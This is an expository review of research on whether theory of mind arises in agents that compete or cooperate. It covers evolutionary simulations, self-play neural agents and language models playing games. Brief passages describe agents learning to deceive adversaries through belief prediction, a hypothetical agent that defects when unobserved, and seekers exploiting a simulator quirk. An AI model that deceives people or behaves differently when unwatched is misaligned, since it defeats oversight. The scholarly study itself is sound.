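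Two 2-ToM agents avoided this trap by making different mistakes about each other. One came to treat its partner as a 0-ToM agent, so it behaved like a 1-ToM agent. The other came to treat its partner as a 1-ToM agent, so it behaved like a 2-ToM agent. A 1-ToM and a 2-ToM agent coordinate well. Orders above the second brought no further gain. Selection quickly removed the 0-ToM agents and more slowly removed the 3-ToM and 4-ToM agents, leaving a stable mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents.

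When the population played both games, similar mixtures of low-order agents prevailed once cooperative encounters were common enough, and in longer games such encounters did not need to be as common. The 0-ToM agents died out whatever the balance between the games, except when each pair met for only one round and could not learn. Devaine and colleagues also added agents that played the equilibrium strategy from game theory, but these never lasted. Agents that repeated whatever had earned them a reward survived only in short games.

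Humphrey's ratchet therefore appears in the competitive game, where it was limited only by the number of orders in the simulation. Humphrey expected time or some other burden to stop the ratchet, but in these simulations cooperation stopped it near second order, even though thinking carried no penalty. People's trouble with deeply nested beliefs could have a similar explanation.

### How large is the advantage?

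In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) found that agents gained little further advantage from theory of mind beyond the second order. Agents played opponents one order lower at rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a game in which players bid numbered tokens over five rounds. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat their opponents. Third-order agents had only a narrow advantage, and fourth-order agents gained almost nothing. In the bidding game, where scores ran from −1 to 1, a third-order agent averaged more than 0.1 only against an opponent that did not learn at all.

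One reason is that an opponent that keeps changing its order of reasoning is hard to predict. Each of these agents makes a separate prediction for every order it can use, and gains confidence in an order when its predictions come true. When a second-order agent meets a third-order one, all its predictions start to fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a zero-order agent. If its opponent adjusts to exploit this, the second-order agent recognises the new pattern and starts using theory of mind again.

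In the simulations by Devaine and colleagues, agents estimate how fast an opponent learns and express their predictions as probabilities. In those by de Weerd and colleagues, agents assume the opponent learns as fast as they do, and each order of theory of mind predicts a single move. These differences may explain why deeper modelling of the opponent helped more in one set of simulations than in the other. Match length probably matters less, because results for rock-paper-scissors changed little when de Weerd and colleagues extended matches from 20 games to 100.

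Another difference between the two studies is that De Weerd and colleagues measured the size of an advantage without simulating evolution, whereas Devaine and colleagues let small advantages accumulate over generations. If one type consistently leaves 1 per cent more offspring than its rival, it will grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 460 generations. If the extra reasoning also reduces its offspring by 2 per cent, it will dwindle instead. Third-order agents with a narrow advantage could therefore take over a simulated population in which extra reasoning carries no penalty, but disappear from a real one.

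Evolution may also favour simpler abilities over theory of mind. In rock-paper-scissors, de Weerd and colleagues found that an agent seemed to gain more from remembering its opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its opponent's mind. In the bidding game, theory of mind brought benefits that memory could not. If a game is simple enough, competition alone may therefore produce agents that remember their opponents' habits but don't model their minds.

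### What the game demands

Cooperation does not necessarily favour theory of mind. In *Selection pressures for a theory-of-mind faculty in artificial agents* (2010), Noble, Hebbron and colleagues placed ten agents on a ring of ten locations. Each agent could see only its own location and the two beside it. Its payoff depended on how many others shared its location, as it would for animals that hunt together or divide a limited supply of food. The researchers tested whether a mutant with a slightly more capable mind could spread through the population.

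Agents that could remember places out of sight spread in a wide range of conditions. Agents that could also represent what others had or had not seen, which is first-order theory of mind, spread only where the payoffs were very competitive, and even there they coexisted with agents that lacked the ability. Second-order theory of mind brought little further benefit. Noble and colleagues concluded that explanations that trace theory of mind to cooperative hunting look weak, because in a world full of cooperative options every agent can do well by pursuing its own payoff.

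This seems to contradict the finding that 0-ToM agents die out in a cooperative game, but the two games pose different problems. In the battle of the sexes, the friends want different things, so each has to guess whether the other will give way. On the ring, an agent surrounded by good cooperative options has much less to guess. Knowing that a game is cooperative is therefore not enough to predict whether theory of mind will evolve. Neither game includes teaching or communication, which are central to Moll and Tomasello's hypothesis, so these results only partly test it.

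The variety of games that agents play also matters. Much earlier work on the evolution of cooperation used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same pair plays repeatedly, a good strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player can follow it without knowing what the other player wants.

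In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul (2020) entered tit-for-tat in tournaments against agents that put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff. Selfish agents gave it no weight, generous ones valued it as much as their own, and spiteful ones wanted it to be low. Each kind came in two versions. One had no theory of mind and assumed its opponent chose at random. The other inferred from its opponent's choices how much weight that opponent gave to others' payoffs.

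| Games in the tournament | Outcome of selection |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | Tit-for-tat dominates |
| Games with the same payoffs for both roles | About 70 per cent selfish without theory of mind, 30 per cent selfish with it |
| Games with almost any payoffs | Selfish with theory of mind dominates |

Copying an opponent's last move is useless when the same move helps the other player in one round and hurts it in the next, but knowledge of what the opponent wants carries over to a new game. Qi and Vul started every population with equal shares of the seven types, so a different starting mix might have produced a different outcome. But their results suggest that researchers who study a single fixed game may underestimate the value of theory of mind.

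### Errors and optimism

In most of these models, agents learn about a particular opponent over many rounds. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studied strangers who meet once to play the centipede game. Two players take turns deciding whether to take 80 per cent of a pot of money or pass. The pot starts at 0.50 and doubles with each pass.

| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
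|---|---|---|
| First player takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second player takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First player takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Second player takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4, the second player gets more by taking (3.20) than by passing (1.60). A first player who foresees this should take at step 3, a second player who foresees that should take at step 2, and so on back to the start. But in most experiments, people stop between a third and two thirds of the way through.

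Each simulated agent inherited a number of reasoning steps, from zero to four, and a belief about when others would take the pot. At each step, it considered whether to take the pot a little earlier than its imagined partner, and it sometimes made mistakes. Lenaerts and colleagues set the error rate and the strength of selection to the values that best matched human behaviour. At those settings, two steps was the most common number, although extra steps carried no penalty.

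The successful agents also tended to overestimate how long others would wait. An agent that begins by expecting its partner never to take, then reasons back a few steps, ends up taking about halfway through, after the pot has grown. In this game, reasoning more deeply mostly means taking earlier, which is a disadvantage in a population where others are willing to wait.

The preference for two steps did not hold in every version of the model. With two other rules for how agents reason, the populations that best matched human behaviour mostly used zero steps or one. When the pot stayed the same size and only its division changed, agents that did no reasoning about their partners were the most common. The model also resembles people partly because Lenaerts and colleagues tuned it to human data.

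Second-order theory of mind appears as a limit in three sets of simulations, but for different reasons. In the battle of the sexes, deeper reasoning doesn't improve coordination. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent becomes erratic. In the centipede game, deeper reasoning makes an agent end the game too soon. This agreement is weak evidence for a general law, since changing the game or the reasoning rule can move the limit. In an earlier model by the economist Dale Stahl, as Lenaerts and colleagues describe it, higher-order players had no advantage over simpler ones that took the right action anyway.

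### An agent that values its own kind

Predicting another player well does not by itself make an agent generous. Suppose each of two players can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If both give, each gains 2 points, and if neither does, each gains nothing. But whatever the other player does, giving leaves a player 1 point worse off, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Devaine and colleagues note that k-ToM agents of every order defect in such games, and conclude that theory of mind alone cannot explain altruism. However, their agents consider only the next move. A selfish agent that looked further ahead might give now to keep its partner giving.

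Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, changed what the agent wants. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values the payoffs of others in proportion to its belief that they share its values. Its utility is

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ · *R*ⱼ,

where *R*ᵢ is its own payoff, *R*ⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and *B*ᵢⱼ is its belief, from 0 to 1, that *j* is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. The sum runs over all the other players. When it can pay 1 to give one other player 3, giving has a utility of −1 + 3*B*, so it gives only if *B* is greater than one third.

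The Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5 that a stranger is the same type as itself. This makes the value of giving +0.5, so it gives at first. It then updates the belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose the remaining probability is split equally between selfish players and unconditional altruists, and players choose the wrong action 1 per cent of the time. If the stranger gives, the belief rises to about 0.66. If the stranger keeps the money, it falls to about 0.02, and the Reciprocator stops giving.

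If Alice refuses to give to Bob after he has refused to give to her, she may be selfish, or she may be a Reciprocator who has concluded that Bob is selfish. To tell the difference, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about his values, which takes second-order theory of mind. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid a long series of nested models by having Bob work out what anyone who saw the same events as he and Alice did would believe. This works as long as Alice and Bob did see the same events.

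The researchers tested the Reciprocator in populations of ten players, alongside selfish players and altruists, in games whose options and payoffs changed every time. The Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair played at least three rounds, but selfish players did better in shorter games. With nine rounds, the Reciprocator outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions went wrong by accident.

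It could even succeed when players never met twice, as long as enough of their actions were visible to everyone. But selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of the actions. These errors do more harm than accidents because players form different beliefs while assuming everyone saw the same thing.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator outcompeted tit-for-tat and other standard strategies in most of the settings tested. It lost to players that always defected when games were short, errors were common or cooperation brought little benefit. Cooperation among the standard strategies broke down when more than 10 per cent of actions went wrong, but the Reciprocator could withstand two to three times as many errors. It can weigh one bad move against a long record of good ones, while a simple strategy reacts to the last move or two.

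The Reciprocator cooperates where k-ToM agents defect because its utility includes the payoffs of others. Deeper recursion would not add those payoffs to a k-ToM agent's utility. Unconditional altruists also did poorly. The Reciprocator succeeds because it values others' payoffs conditionally and can tell which agents do the same.

A harder test would include a selfish agent with theory of mind that planned ahead. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no agent can imitate the Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. But an agent could adopt it while doing so was advantageous, then defect in the last round or whenever nobody was watching. The selfish players in their simulations did not plan this way. The selfish agents with theory of mind that won Qi and Vul's most varied tournament did not face this test either, because their generous opponents put a fixed weight on others' payoffs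 and could not withdraw their goodwill. Neither study therefore shows how a reciprocator that can withdraw its goodwill would fare against a selfish agent that cooperates only until defecting benefits it more.

### What the modellers supplied

In all these simulations, researchers programmed the theory of mind themselves. Devaine and colleagues supplied five orders of reasoning, and selection changed only how common each one was. In the simulations by Noble and colleagues, new levels appeared by mutation one at a time, but each appeared complete. These results are evidence about which abilities selection would keep once they existed. They leave open whether selection could build those abilities from something simpler. Neural networks trained against one another are a better test of that, since nobody programs them with an order of reasoning.

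The researchers also chose the agents' utility functions. Every k-ToM agent's utility was its own payoff, so selection could make the population better at prediction but could not make it kinder. Qi and Vul allowed three fixed attitudes to others, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allowed one that depended on who the others were. The utility of their winning agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, included its partners' payoffs, but its survival depended only on its own. It spread because it earned more for itself.

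## Neural network agents trained against one another

Unlike a k-ToM agent, a neural network starts with random parameters and no built-in way of reasoning about opponents. If networks that trained together learned to track one another's beliefs, training would have produced theory of mind from something simpler.

In most research that trains neural network agents against one another, the agents have no explicit representation of each other, as Reuth Mirsky and colleagues point out in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, so any model of another mind would have to emerge during training.

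### Six strategies in hide and seek

The best-known example of what competition can produce is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, drag objects and lock them so that only their own team could unlock them. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. After that, the hiders received +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. No agent was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

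The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages.

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the simulation that surprised the researchers.
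6. Hiders locked every box before building.

Each new strategy pressured the other team to adapt, much as in Humphrey's ratchet. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum because the agents keep creating new problems for one another that no engineer has to design.

The hiders' network could have learned to lock away all the spare boxes without representing what the seekers might do with them, though a person who did the same would probably be thinking about that. In some games, hiders happened to lock more boxes and were found less often, so the training algorithm made locking more likely. The hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can move, so they are not responding to anything those particular seekers have done. The training process responded to the seekers' strategies, but the trained hiders may simply have a good routine, which they might also use against seekers that had never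 learned to climb.

Hiders must be sensitive to what seekers can see, since their reward depends on it, but tracking what seekers believe is a further step. A seeker that watches a hider enter a shelter and then looks away will have a false belief if the hider slips out. A hider that understood this could exploit it, but Baker and colleagues did not test for that. They tested the agents on five other tasks involving memory, hidden objects and building. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of the tasks than agents trained from scratch or rewarded for exploring. At counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall, they did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring. This is a modest result, because agents would need to keep track of hidden objects before they could keep track of where someone else thinks those objects are.

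### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

A poker program can calculate how often to bluff without knowing anything about its opponent. Bluffing well is therefore not enough to show that the program understands belief, even though a bluff succeeds only if the other player takes it seriously.

Suppose there is 1 point in the pot, and Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. She can bet 1 point or check, which means showing her hand without betting. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her bet. Ann always bets with the unbeatable hand and bluffs with half of her worthless ones. If Ben calls with probability *c*, her average payoff is

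½(1 + *c*) + ¼(1 − 2*c*) + ¼ · 0 = 0.75.

The *c* cancels, so it makes no difference to her how often he calls.

| Ann's strategy with worthless hands | Ben always folds | Ben calls half the time | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bluff half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluff | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Bluffing half the time is Ann's part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The calculation takes account of Ben's ignorance of her cards, but any opponent in his seat would be equally ignorant. Ann can follow the strategy by looking up a number and tossing a coin. Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program that beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, relied mainly on approximating an equilibrium rather than on profiling its opponents.

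The table also shows how much Ann could gain by modelling Ben. If he always folds or always calls, she can earn 1 point instead of 0.75 by abandoning the equilibrium. A player who models opponents should therefore depart from equilibrium in different ways against different people. Even that would be weak evidence of belief attribution, because Ann could do it by counting Ben's folds, as a 0-ToM agent would. Self-play may also provide little practice at adapting to opponents, because both copies of a program have fewer weaknesses to exploit as they approach equilibrium.

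### When a rival can see the food

Experiments with chimpanzees suggest a more direct test. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in cages facing each other, with food between them. The dominant animal usually takes any food that both can reach. When an obstacle hid one piece from the dominant chimpanzee, the subordinate got more food, as if it knew that its rival could not see that piece.

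Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a neural network on a simplified version. The network controlled a subordinate on a grid with one piece of food and one dominant. It earned 1,000 points for eating the food if the food was outside the dominant's field of view and lost 1,000 if it was inside. After 20 million steps of training, the best agent took the food in 93.4 per cent of the cases where it was safe and avoided it in 99.3 per cent of those where it was not.

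The better viewpoint depended on the task. Some networks received a fixed overhead map, and others received a view centred on the agent. When Labash and colleagues trained the networks only to classify whether the dominant agent could see the food, those with the map learned faster. When the agents had to learn from reward to walk to the food, they did best with a self-centred view and self-centred controls, such as "forward" instead of "north". Agents with the worst of the four combinations of view and controls took only a third of the safe food. An agent can therefore fail this kind of test because it has trouble turning information into movement, even if the information about its rival is easy to extract.

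The dominant agent in this experiment did not learn, and the researchers wrote the penalty for being seen into the reward. The result is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning but not about the selection route, which requires other agents that adapt. Labash and colleagues note that chimpanzees pass the task without training on it, whereas their agents practised it for thousands of episodes. They suggest calling the agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking, below the level at which a child knows what someone else can see.

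Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, later used this experiment as an example of a possible shortcut. The grid had no obstacles, so an agent could succeed by combining the dominant's position and orientation with the position of the food. But people also use positions and directions to work out what someone can see, so using them doesn't by itself show that the agent took a shortcut. It also matters whether the agent's method works in other settings. If a wall stood between the dominant and the food, an agent that had learned only one geometric rule would go wrong, while one that had learned something about seeing might not.

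A false-belief test would be harder still. The experimenter could let the dominant agent see the food, block its view and then move the food. The dominant should then head for the old place, leaving the new one safe for the subordinate. A rule based on where the dominant is currently looking would not be enough, because the subordinate would have to remember what the dominant had seen earlier.

### Other agents' goals inside a network

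Another way to look for theory of mind is to examine the network itself. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents shared a reward rather than competing, but the experiment still fits the selection route because each agent had to adapt to two partners that were also learning.

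After training the agents, the researchers ran 4,000 test games and used probes to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which landmark each of the others would end up covering. Probes on the network's first layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and did better than probes on the raw input. The network had therefore made information about the others' destinations more explicit than it was in the agent's observations.

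This information may have been a prediction based on the layout. The agents had no memory and saw the others' positions but not their velocities, so they could not tell which way anyone was heading. The probes also beat chance at the first step of each game, before any movement could have revealed a goal. Predicting that a partner will go to the nearest free landmark helps an agent coordinate, but the agent has not inferred an intention from behaviour.

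The agents' performance with unfamiliar partners was stronger evidence against the idea that they acted on their partners' goals. Under the standard training method, each agent had come to favour one landmark. In one run, the third agent covered the third landmark in 99 per cent of successful games. Matiisen and colleagues then paired it with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of games when the scripted agents left the third one free, but in only 5 or 2 per cent when they left the first or second free. An agent that inferred its partners' goals and acted on them would have gone to whichever landmark remained.

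The training was partly at fault, because agents that always play with the same partners can divide the work by habit. When the researchers shuffled the agents' positions in the input from game to game, the agents did about as well with the scripted partners as with one another. The researchers had used this version of the agents for the probes, because otherwise a probe could succeed just by predicting each agent's favourite.

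The 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment in which agents had to watch each other. Two agents with memory headed for separate goals through three corridors and lost points if they collided. Neither was given the other's goal. A probe on one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor no better than chance at the start of a game (a score of 0.34 out of 1), but scored 0.90 by the fifth step. Here the information must have come from the partner's movements.

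But when the experimenter added the pattern for a particular corridor to the agent's activity, its immediate choices shifted slightly and its route did not change. Either the agent did not rely on that information, or the probe had found a pattern that the agent did not use to make decisions. The two agents also shared all their parameters, so each could have been anticipating a copy of itself. Baker and colleagues' agents shared parameters too, although agents with separate networks reached the same six stages more slowly.

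### Keeping track of who has heard what

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduced SymmToM, a game centred on what agents know rather than on their goals or lines of sight. Three or four agents move around a grid, each starting with a few pieces of information. They earn points by gathering pieces they lack and passing on pieces that others lack. Every agent can see the whole grid but can hear only its immediate neighbours, so it has to guess what agents farther away tell each other. An agent that has collected every piece can visit its base for a large reward, but then forgets what it learned from others.

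Sclar and colleagues compared agents with no memory, agents with a general-purpose memory, and agents with a built-in record of which agent knew which piece of information. They tried three versions of the record, each with different assumptions about conversations out of earshot. For comparison, they also tested an agent that was given what everyone actually knew, and a scripted agent that walked to the centre and recited each piece it knew in turn. The table gives the average reward for four agents on a six-by-six grid.

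| Agent | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 22 | 13 |
| General-purpose memory | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Built-in record, assumes nothing was said out of earshot | 40 | 31 | 25 |
| Built-in record, assumes the most rewarding piece was said | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| Built-in record, learns to estimate what was said | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Receives everyone's true knowledge | 70 | 47 | 32 |
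| Scripted routine | 60 | 74 | 74 |

Across all twelve settings of the game, the best agent with a built-in record of what others knew scored 42 per cent higher on average than the one with a general-purpose memory. Tracking what others knew therefore raised scores, and training on reward alone had not produced anything as useful. The version that had to learn part of the record itself was usually the weakest of the three. This is some evidence that training can fail to produce theory of mind even when there is selection pressure for it.

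The networks were small, though, and trained for only 60,000 games, while the hiders needed about 25 million to start building shelters. Reward is also a poor measure of theory of mind in this game, because the scripted routine kept no record of what anyone else knew and still beat every trained agent when there were eight or twelve pieces.

Sclar and colleagues therefore added tests in which they controlled some of the agents. One test required the agent to remember what it had heard, and another required it to work out what two others had probably told each other out of earshot. The agents mostly failed both. Failure on the first test makes the second hard to interpret, since an agent that cannot use its own memory will also struggle to work out what others remember. The agents did better on a test in which the right move was to intercept an agent on its way to find someone else, succeeding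 about 75 per cent of the time. But the agent with no memory did about as well as the others, and Sclar and colleagues suspect that seeing another agent move was enough of a cue.

These tests concern ignorance more than false belief. An agent in them may not have heard a piece of information, whereas Sally has a specific, mistaken belief about where to look.

### How to rule out shortcuts

Aru and colleagues think the problem begins with training agents on the test itself. Agents learn whatever brings reward, so they may learn a simpler rule than theory of mind if it works. In repeated dilemmas, an agent playing tit-for-tat can appear to predict what the other player will do. Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, has become a popular test because a good hint depends on what a partner already knows. Aru and colleagues expect agents to find statistical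 regularities there too. They say the experiments had not ruled out these shortcuts, but they do not claim to have shown that any agent used them.

Children acquire theory of mind without practising the Sally-Anne task, which tests part of that ability. Aru and colleagues recommend that machines also acquire it without training on the tasks used to test it.

- Train agents in an open-ended world with many tasks and many other agents, and keep the theory-of-mind tests for afterwards.
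- Use probes to look for internal activity that represents what another agent sees, wants or believes.
- Remove the part of the network that carries it, and check whether the agent can still do the task. If it can, it was probably using a shortcut, or that part was unnecessary.

The last step needs a control, because if the same part of the network also helps the agent find its way around, removing it would ruin the agent's play for reasons unrelated to other minds. It would be stronger evidence if the agent then failed when its rival had a false belief but still did well when the rival had watched the food move.

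When Aru and colleagues wrote, the closest thing to such a world was XLand, a DeepMind environment whose tasks range from full cooperation to full competition. Agents trained there learned complex strategies, but Aru and colleagues said it was unknown whether these included theory of mind. On their account, XLand is therefore not evidence for or against the selection route. Memorised routines would have been less useful across such varied tasks than in a single game, so XLand is a better place to look for theory of mind.

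Aru and colleagues did not expect theory of mind to appear from open-ended play alone. Aru and Vicente had already concluded in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) that scaling up the algorithms of the time would most likely not produce human-level theory of mind. Infants start with a tendency to attend to faces, voices and eyes, and networks might need something similar. Aru and colleagues also knew of no evidence that an understanding of false beliefs can develop without language. The homesigners in Nicaragua fit this view, but the disputed eye-tracking experiments with apes count against it. If this view is right, agents that compete without language might learn only what a rival can see and where it is going.

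### Belief models that researchers build in

Other researchers have avoided the problem by building a model of other minds into the agents. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a layer for its beliefs and trained that layer on the true facts of the game. They also rewarded some agents for predicting the contents of the other agents' belief layers.

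In the game, one of two landmarks is the target. Two cooperating agents receive a signal of their distance from the target and try to stay close to it while keeping an adversary away. The adversary has to work out which landmark is the target by watching the two agents.

| Version | Reward of the pair | Reward of the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No belief layers | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Belief layers only | 2.21 | −15.17 |
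| The pair also earns reward for predicting beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary also earns reward for predicting beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the extra reward did better, and its opponents did worse. With the reward, the pair sometimes swapped landmarks during a game, and the adversary moved more decisively. The results are averages over five training runs in one simple game, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary. They suggest that predicting beliefs helps an agent deceive others and avoid being deceived. They cannot show that competition would have produced this ability on its own, because the researchers defined the beliefs, supplied the correct answers during training and rewarded good predictions.

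In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network learns to recognise intentions in the cooking game Overcooked, such as picking up an onion, from labels that the game provides. Like the ToMnet of Rabinowitz and colleagues, it learns about other agents from examples with known answers, not from the rewards of interacting with them.

*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One copy of the model acts as a partner and writes out its reasoning. The researchers sample the partner's internal activity ten times as it writes, and train the other copy to produce matching patterns from its own observations. During a game, the trained copy generates these patterns before deciding what to do.

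The paper describes this as self-play, but the game score is not used in training. The model improves by matching its partner's thoughts, so the gains are not evidence for the selection route. The model also started with what it had learned from human text.

The method did improve play with new partners, with whom Matiisen and colleagues' agents had failed. Training raised the model's average score in Overcooked from 94.7 to 106.7 when its partner was a copy of the original model. The score rose by 17.3 points when the partner was GPT-5.4, which had not been used in training. When asked what its partner thought it was trying to do, the model chose correctly from six options 52 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent.

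Sivakumaran and colleagues also built a Sally-Anne test in the Overcooked kitchen. One player puts three ingredients in cupboards and leaves, a second player moves them, and the model has to say where the first player will look for them. Training raised accuracy from 74 to 88 per cent over 50 trials. The untrained model also reached 88 per cent when it produced three chains of reasoning and took the majority answer. The first player was absent for every move, so a model that always named the original cupboards would have scored 100 per cent.

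## Language models as players, before and after self-play

Neural networks that start from random parameters have shown little sign of tracking beliefs when they compete. A language model starts a game with whatever it learned about people from its training text, so it might need much less practice. Most tests of that knowledge use questions about characters in a story, which a model can answer without having to act on its answers. In a game, the model has to choose a move, and its opponent may adapt to that choice.

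### Predicting a partner and playing well against it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions well to them. Psychologists seldom test the two separately, because a person who can predict what others will do normally acts on that prediction.

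Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player that always makes the winning move scores 1 point per round, while one that chooses at random averages zero. The researchers prompted the model separately for its own move and for its prediction of the partner's move.

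Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8 per cent of its partner's moves correctly. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its errors would have lowered its score by only about 0.048 points per round (0.032 × 1.5), since a wrong prediction leads to either a tie, which is 1 point worse than a win, or a loss, which is 2 points worse. It actually scored 0.97 points per round below perfect play, about the same shortfall as random play.

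| Player | Correct predictions (per cent) | Shortfall if it acted on its predictions | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 63.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The newer Llama 3 played better, but it still fell short by 0.24 points per round when its prompt stated the partner's next move. The reasoning model in the bottom row played almost perfectly but predicted poorly, so its predictions cannot have guided its moves. But when the partner followed a tit-for-tat rule instead of repeating one move, the model's shortfall rose to 0.91.

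The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap. But the partner in this game always chooses rock, so it has no beliefs worth modelling, and a 0-ToM agent, which only counts past moves, would soon beat it. A model's failure against such a partner is therefore informative, while success shows only that the model can exploit a habit. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definition of functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of another mind. Llama 2's accurate predictions also have a simple explanation, because a text predictor can easily continue a long run of "rock".

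### Hide and seek against opponents with known beliefs

A harder test needs an opponent that forms beliefs about the model, and a way to check those beliefs. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used k-ToM agents, the simulated players that treat their opponent as a lower-order learner. Software computes these agents' beliefs, so the researchers knew the probability the opponent assigned to each of the model's options in every round. They could then separately evaluate the model's score, its forecasts of the opponent's moves and its reports of the opponent's beliefs.

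The game was the two-choice hide and seek from the evolutionary simulations, with a point won or lost in each of 50 rounds. A player who chose by coin toss would score zero on average against any opponent.

Most of the models did worse than that against a 2-ToM agent. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters averaged −4.9 points per match as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The version with 72 billion parameters averaged −13.0 and −16.1, and the sizes in between showed no steady trend. A score of −13 means winning 37 per cent of rounds, so the agent predicted the model much better than the model predicted the agent.

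More reasoning effort did not reliably help either. As hider against the 2-ToM agent, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B averaged −1.6 points at low effort, −3.0 at medium and −2.3 at high. Google's Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, exploited a fixed rule almost perfectly, scoring +43.9 as hider against an opponent that repeated every winning move and switched after every loss. It had no advantage over the 2-ToM agent, which was learning about it, and scored −1.8.

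In another version, the models had to name the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per match, while its gain of 1.7 points as seeker could be due to chance. The same requirement lowered the score of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters by about 30 points against the opponent with the fixed rule. A seeker only has to look where it expects the hider to be. In a separate check on the 7-billion-parameter model as seeker, however, the best reply it named was consistent with its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, which shows the knowing-doing gap within a single answer.

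### What GPT-5.4 could do with a belief

Xie and colleagues then used recorded matches to identify which step was difficult for GPT-5.4. When they gave it the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, so the arithmetic of nested beliefs was not the main obstacle.

Without the rules, GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the moves so far. Its reports of those beliefs had a mean squared error of 0.027 (a typical error of about 16 percentage points), compared with 0.013 (about 11 points) for a constant guess of 50 per cent. The constant guess is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs often stayed fairly close to 50 per cent, but a model that tracked those beliefs well should still beat it. Asking for a belief report before a forecast did not reliably improve the forecast.

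The record of past moves contained useful information, and better forecasts than GPT-5.4's were possible. A predictor trained on other matches of the same kind forecast the opponent's moves with about a third of GPT-5.4's squared error, though it had seen many such opponents and GPT-5.4 had not.

In the last test, GPT-5.4 chose a move after receiving a figure for the opponent's belief. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7 per cent) when the figure was its own estimate, and in 52 of 54 (96.3 per cent) when the figure was the opponent's true belief. Beliefs taken from other matches led to much worse choices than the true ones, so GPT-5.4 was responding to the content of the belief and not merely to having one in the prompt.

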